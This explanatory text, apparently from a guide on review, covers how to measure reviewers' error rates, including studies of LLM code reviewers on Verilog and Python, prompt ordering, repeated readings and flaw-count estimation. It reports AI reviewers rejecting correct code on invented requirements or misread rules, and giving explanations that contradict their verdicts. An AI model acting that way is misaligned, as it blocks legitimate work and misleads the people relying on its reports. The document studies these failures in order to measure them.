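The council could also pay for a survey, wait for another town's results or look for a change that makes sense whichever side is right, such as clearer instructions on the ballot. Some decisions, such as demolishing a historic building, can't be tried out first or reversed. For these, the people in charge should agree before the review whether the plan goes ahead if the verdict is undecided.

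## Measuring a reviewer's errors and reporting what was checked

Before relying on a reviewer, people can test it on a mix of sound artifacts and artifacts with known defects.

### Planted defects

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two. An earlier summary in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts* gives a range from none to five. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no clear difference to how many weaknesses they found. In a later trial described in *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers for the *BMJ*, another medical journal, found an average of about three or fewer of the nine major errors in each paper.

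Everyone in the 1998 trial received the weakened paper, so the trial measured catch but not over-rejection. A fuller test has four steps:

1. Pair each defective artifact with a sound version of the same artifact, and confirm both labels with an outside check.
2. Show the reviewer one version at a time, without revealing how many are defective.
3. Count a defect as caught only if the reviewer identifies it.
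4. Report catch and over-rejection separately, with the number of artifacts behind each.

A small test can miss a reviewer's errors. A reviewer that wrongly rejects 14% of sound artifacts still has about a one-in-20 chance of accepting all of them in a test of 20 sound artifacts.

Scoring an AI reviewer by its agreement with human reviews would penalise it for a correct point that no human raised and reward it for repeating a human's mistake. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) examined human reviews of 3,900 machine-learning papers. On average, a paper's reviewers together covered only 9.2 of 23 possible topics. For 76% of the papers, a model flagged at least one reviewer comment as wrong, based on the authors' replies and the conference's summary.

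### Reviewers that reject correct hardware code

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) used matched pairs to test 12 models on Verilog, a language for describing chip circuits. Each of the 114 pairs contains a correct module and a buggy one for the same specification, and simulation confirmed the labels. Code-writing models made 97 of the bugs by accident, and engineers planted the other 17. The 12 reviewing models saw the specification and one module, and could not run anything.

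Together, the 12 models missed bugs in 59 of 1,368 reviews of buggy modules (4.3%) and rejected correct modules in 325 of 1,368 reviews (23.8%). The table shows six of the models.

| Reviewer | Catch | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% |

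If one module in ten were defective, about 86% of Claude Haiku 5.5's rejections would be right, compared with 16% of GPT-4.1's, even though GPT-4.1 has a slightly higher catch rate.

Many false rejections came from misapplied Verilog rules. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, claimed that a calculation would lose its upper bits, although Verilog widens the calculation to fit its destination. In other false rejections, the reviewer invented timing requirements or objected to legal constructs.

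A reviewer can also correctly reject a module for the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that could reset without waiting for the clock, although the specification required it to wait. But they objected to a legal code construct and never mentioned the reset. Two model judges, with a third to break ties, examined all 1,309 correct rejections and found that 94% identified the real defect. Llama rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41%.

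### Asking for the reason first

A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot change the verdict. Mahmud's standard format put the verdict first, and in 15 responses the explanation contradicted it. For example, Gemma 4 31B accepted a module and then concluded that it was buggy.

Mahmud next asked the models to give their reason before their verdict and to trace the signals step by step. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 86.0%, and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B each gained more than 11 points. The strongest models' accuracy changed little.

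Mahmud tested each instruction separately on the three models that had gained most. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points. Asking for step-by-step tracing after the verdict lowered it by 1.3 points, while the two instructions together raised it by 13.2.

The accuracy figures don't show that two of the three models missed more bugs than they did with the original format. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 22 correct modules instead of 67, but it missed 10 bugs instead of 2. GPT-4.1 mini's false rejections fell from 61 to 21, while its missed bugs rose from 3 to 16. Gemma rejected fewer correct modules without missing more bugs. The original format might be the better choice for a chip that is expensive to correct after manufacture.

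### Artificial defects and wrong labels

Artificial defects can make a reviewer look better than it is. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also tested the models on buggy versions made by changing one element of the correct code, such as an operator. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). A plausible explanation is that an artificial bug changes a single visible detail, while a model's own bug sits in code that looks right as a whole. Over-rejection barely changed, because the correct modules were the same.

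Wrong labels can distort the results even more. Six other modules were labeled buggy but had failed their tests only because of the way the simulator worked. They accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses before Mahmud removed them. Another module, which all 12 models rejected, was labeled correct but turned out to conflict with its specification.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes a similar problem with small scientific reports. A model objected to 12 of 74 supposedly sound reports, and 8 of those objections identified real mistakes in the test materials. Anyone who runs such a test should read every apparent false alarm before counting it against the reviewer.

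### False reasons for rejecting correct code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Jin and Chen gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. They sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason the model gave.

| Reason | Share | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The algorithm is wrong or leaves out a step. |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The code breaks a rule that the task does not contain. |
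| Boundary error | 13.2% | The code stops one step too early or too late. |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The code breaks a rule that the model has misunderstood. |
| Other reasons | 12.8% | The code might crash, run slowly or be hard to read. |

Most of these claims are easy to test if the reviewer has to be specific. Jin and Chen suggest that a model should quote the requirement the code supposedly violates and give an input on which the code fails. A model that invented the requirement has nothing to quote, and anyone can check a claimed boundary error by running the code on the input.

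Asking a model for more than a verdict sometimes made it reject many more correct programs. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of correct programs when it answered only yes or no. This rose to 74.1% when it had to explain its answer and 87.9% when it also had to propose a fix. The effect was smaller or less consistent in the other models.

This does not contradict Mahmud's finding, because Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. The longest prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have suggested that the code contained an error.

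Jin and Chen also built a filter that tests the proposed fix by running both the original program and the fixed one. If both pass the tests and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary and the filter accepts the original. On HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, average over-rejection fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the share of buggy programs accepted rose only slightly for most models. However, the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which a reviewer of new code would not have.

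### Reading the same code again

If one review misses a defect, another may find it. Dong measured this with 110 faulty Python functions and 150 correct ones. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed each function eight times, and a function counted as rejected if any review raised a serious objection. Dong also pooled 20 reviews by three models and ran a similar test on steps from scientific programs, 81 faulty and 150 correct.

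| Code | Readings | Catch | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1 | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| General | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General, three models | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Scientific, whole problem as the task | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific, one step as the task | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% |
| Scientific, one step as the task | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% |

For general code, the eighth reading still raised the share of faulty functions caught by 1.9 percentage points. But the share of correct functions rejected grew proportionally faster, so each rejection became weaker evidence of a defect. If half the functions were faulty, about 70% of rejections would be right after one reading, 65% after eight and 57% after the 20 pooled readings.

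A majority vote avoids most of these extra false alarms, but it helps only if a model makes different errors each time. In Mahmud's experiment, five votes from the same model were identical for 93% to 94% of the modules, and voting never improved accuracy.

The results for scientific code depended heavily on how Dong described the task. When Dong presented the whole research problem as the task, the model sometimes objected that a single step did not solve it. Naming the step as the task nearly halved how often the model rejected correct steps, but the model also caught fewer incorrect ones.

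The higher catch rate for scientific code does not show that its defects are easier to find. The faulty general functions had already passed one set of tests and failed only a hidden set, while the scientific code had not been through earlier tests. An expert audit that Dong cites also found that some of the scientific tests reject correct solutions.

A reviewer's error rates also depend on the decision rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 4 of the 110 faulty functions when Dong counted only serious objections, and 65 when any objection was enough. The share of correct functions it rejected also rose, from 3.3% to 34.0%. Measured error rates apply only to the instructions and decision rule used in the test, so a reviewer needs a new test when either changes.

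For 57 of the 110 faulty functions, no reading by any of the three models led to a rejection. Two models judged that in 44 of these cases the specification did not determine what result the hidden tests required. One of those two models was the AI agent that ran the study, and no person checked the judgements. If the judgements are right, most of the 57 cases needed a clearer specification more than another reading.

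### Estimating how many flaws remain

Nobody knows how many flaws a new artifact has. The overlap between the flaws two reviewers find gives a rough estimate, much as biologists estimate an animal population by marking some animals and seeing how many of them they catch again.

Suppose Ana finds 12 flaws in a report and Ben finds 10, with 6 in common. Ben found half of Ana's flaws, which suggests that he finds about half of all flaws. His 10 would then be half of the total:

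estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain.

The estimate assumes that Ana's chance of finding a flaw does not depend on whether Ben found it. Suppose there are really *N* flaws. Ana finds a share *a* of them, Ben finds a share *b*, and both find a share *j*. The method gives

estimated total = (*aN* × *bN*) / (*jN*) = *N* × *ab* / *j*.

If their findings are independent, *j* equals *ab* and the estimate is right on average, apart from a small error due to chance. If they tend to find the same flaws, *j* is larger than *ab* and the estimate is too low.

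For example, suppose a report has 20 obvious flaws, each of which a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, two reviewers would find 18 flaws each, with 13 in common. The estimated total is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25, although there are 40. Together the reviewers have found 23, so they would expect about 2 more, but 17 remain.

Flaws that neither reviewer can see don't affect the overlap. If Ana and Ben share a false assumption that hides another 10 flaws, they will still estimate 20 flaws when there are 30. AI reviewers are especially prone to this problem because they often raise the same points, as the expert ratings of reviews of *Nature* papers showed.

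Other mistakes raise the estimate. If two of the flaws that only Ben reported turn out to be false, the estimate falls from 20 to 12 × 8 / 6 = 16, so reviewers should confirm the flaws before counting them. The estimate will also be too high if Ana concentrates on the statistics and Ben on the references, because they will have few findings in common. Small counts also make the estimate less certain. With five shared flaws instead of six, it would be 24, and with seven it would be about 17.

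If the estimated total number of flaws is well above the number found, there is reason to keep looking. A low estimate is much less informative, particularly when the reviewers are similar.

### Five verdicts

A review should show readers which claims the reviewer checked and how. The auditing system in Dong's study distinguishes between findings that a program can reproduce and objections that a model generated. It also records which version of the work each verdict applies to. A written review can follow the same principle by giving each claim one of five verdicts.

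| Verdict | When it applies | Evidence to include |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and held | An outside check supports the claim as stated. | The check, its result and the version it covered |
| Checked and failed | An outside check contradicts the claim. | A witness, such as an input with the expected and actual outputs |
| Check inconclusive | The reviewer ran a check, but it did not settle the claim. | The result and what would settle the claim |
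| Checkable but not checked | A suitable check exists, but nobody has completed it. | The check, its cost and the reason for the delay |
| No check exists | The claim rests on judgement, or the necessary evidence is out of reach. | The reasons on each side and who gave them |

If a model objects to a claim and nobody tests the objection, the claim remains "checkable but not checked". The reviewer can still report the objection, along with how often the model caught errors and how often it rejected correct claims when tested on similar work.

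### The completed report on the faster program

The reviewer can now complete the report on the program that searches log files. Suppose the programmer explains that "30% faster" means 30% less time per search, and the checks give these results.

| | Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The change makes the program 30% faster. | Check inconclusive | On 200 files from real searches, three runs showed savings of 6%, 19% and 31%. Other programs were using the server. |
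| 2 | On 50 benchmark files, the mean run time fell from 8.0 to 5.6 seconds. | Checked and held | Ten runs of each version on the same machine averaged 8.0 and 5.6 seconds. |
| 3 | That is a reduction of 30%. | Checked and held | (8.0 − 5.6) / 8.0 = 0.30 |
| 4 | The new version passes all 212 existing tests. | Checked and held | All 212 tests passed in two separate runs. |
| 5 | The output is the same as before for every valid log file. | Checked and failed | The versions give different results for a two-line file with two time zones. |
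| 6 | The program parses each distinct date only once. | Checked and held | The code stores each parsed date, and a file with 40 distinct dates led to 40 calls to the parser. |
| 7 | A file with *n* lines and *k* distinct dates needs *k* parses instead of *n*. | Checked and failed | Some lines have no date. The old version needed 900 parses for a file with 1,000 lines. |
| 8 | According to the manual, several threads can safely share a parsed date. | Checked and held | The manual for the installed version contains this statement. Nobody has tested the library itself. |
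| 9 | The change will cut next month's server bill by at least 10%. | Checkable but not checked | The bill is not yet available. The comparison will allow for changes in prices and usage. |
| 10 | The gain is worth the extra complexity. | No check exists | Two of the three maintainers agree. The other expects the stored dates to cause more bugs. |

The file that shows that sentence 5 is false has two lines, both marked 09:00 on the same winter day, the first in London time and the second in Paris time. A user searches for entries before 08:30 London time. The old version returns the Paris line, because 09:00 in Paris is 08:00 in London. The new version reuses the parsed London date for both lines, so it returns nothing.

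Half of the claims are correct, but sentence 5 is wrong, which means users can get incorrect search results. The error in sentence 7 matters much less, because the new version still parses fewer dates.

The reviewer should decide before running the checks which claims the recommendation depends on. Here, the change is useful only if the search results stay correct (sentence 5) and users' searches take less time (sentence 1). The reviewer can then apply a simple rule:

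- If either essential claim fails, recommend against releasing this version.
- If neither fails but one remains unsettled, ask for more evidence or recommend a small, reversible trial.
- If both hold, leave the decision about complexity to the maintainers.

Because sentence 5 failed, the reviewer recommends against release:

"Do not release this version. It can return wrong results when a file contains more than one time zone, and the attached two-line file reproduces the error. Store the time zone with each date, then compare the outputs again. The program is 30% faster on the benchmark files, but the gain on users' files is uncertain. Measure the speed again when the server is not running other programs."

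The fix will change the code, so the reviewer also has to repeat the existing tests, the benchmark timings and the count of parser calls.

Suppose the corrected version then matches the old one on every file the reviewer tries. Sentence 5 becomes "check inconclusive", because other valid log files remain untested. If the new measurements also show a useful gain in speed, the reviewer could recommend a trial with a few users. The old version would run alongside the new one and supply the search results, so any remaining error would show up without affecting users.
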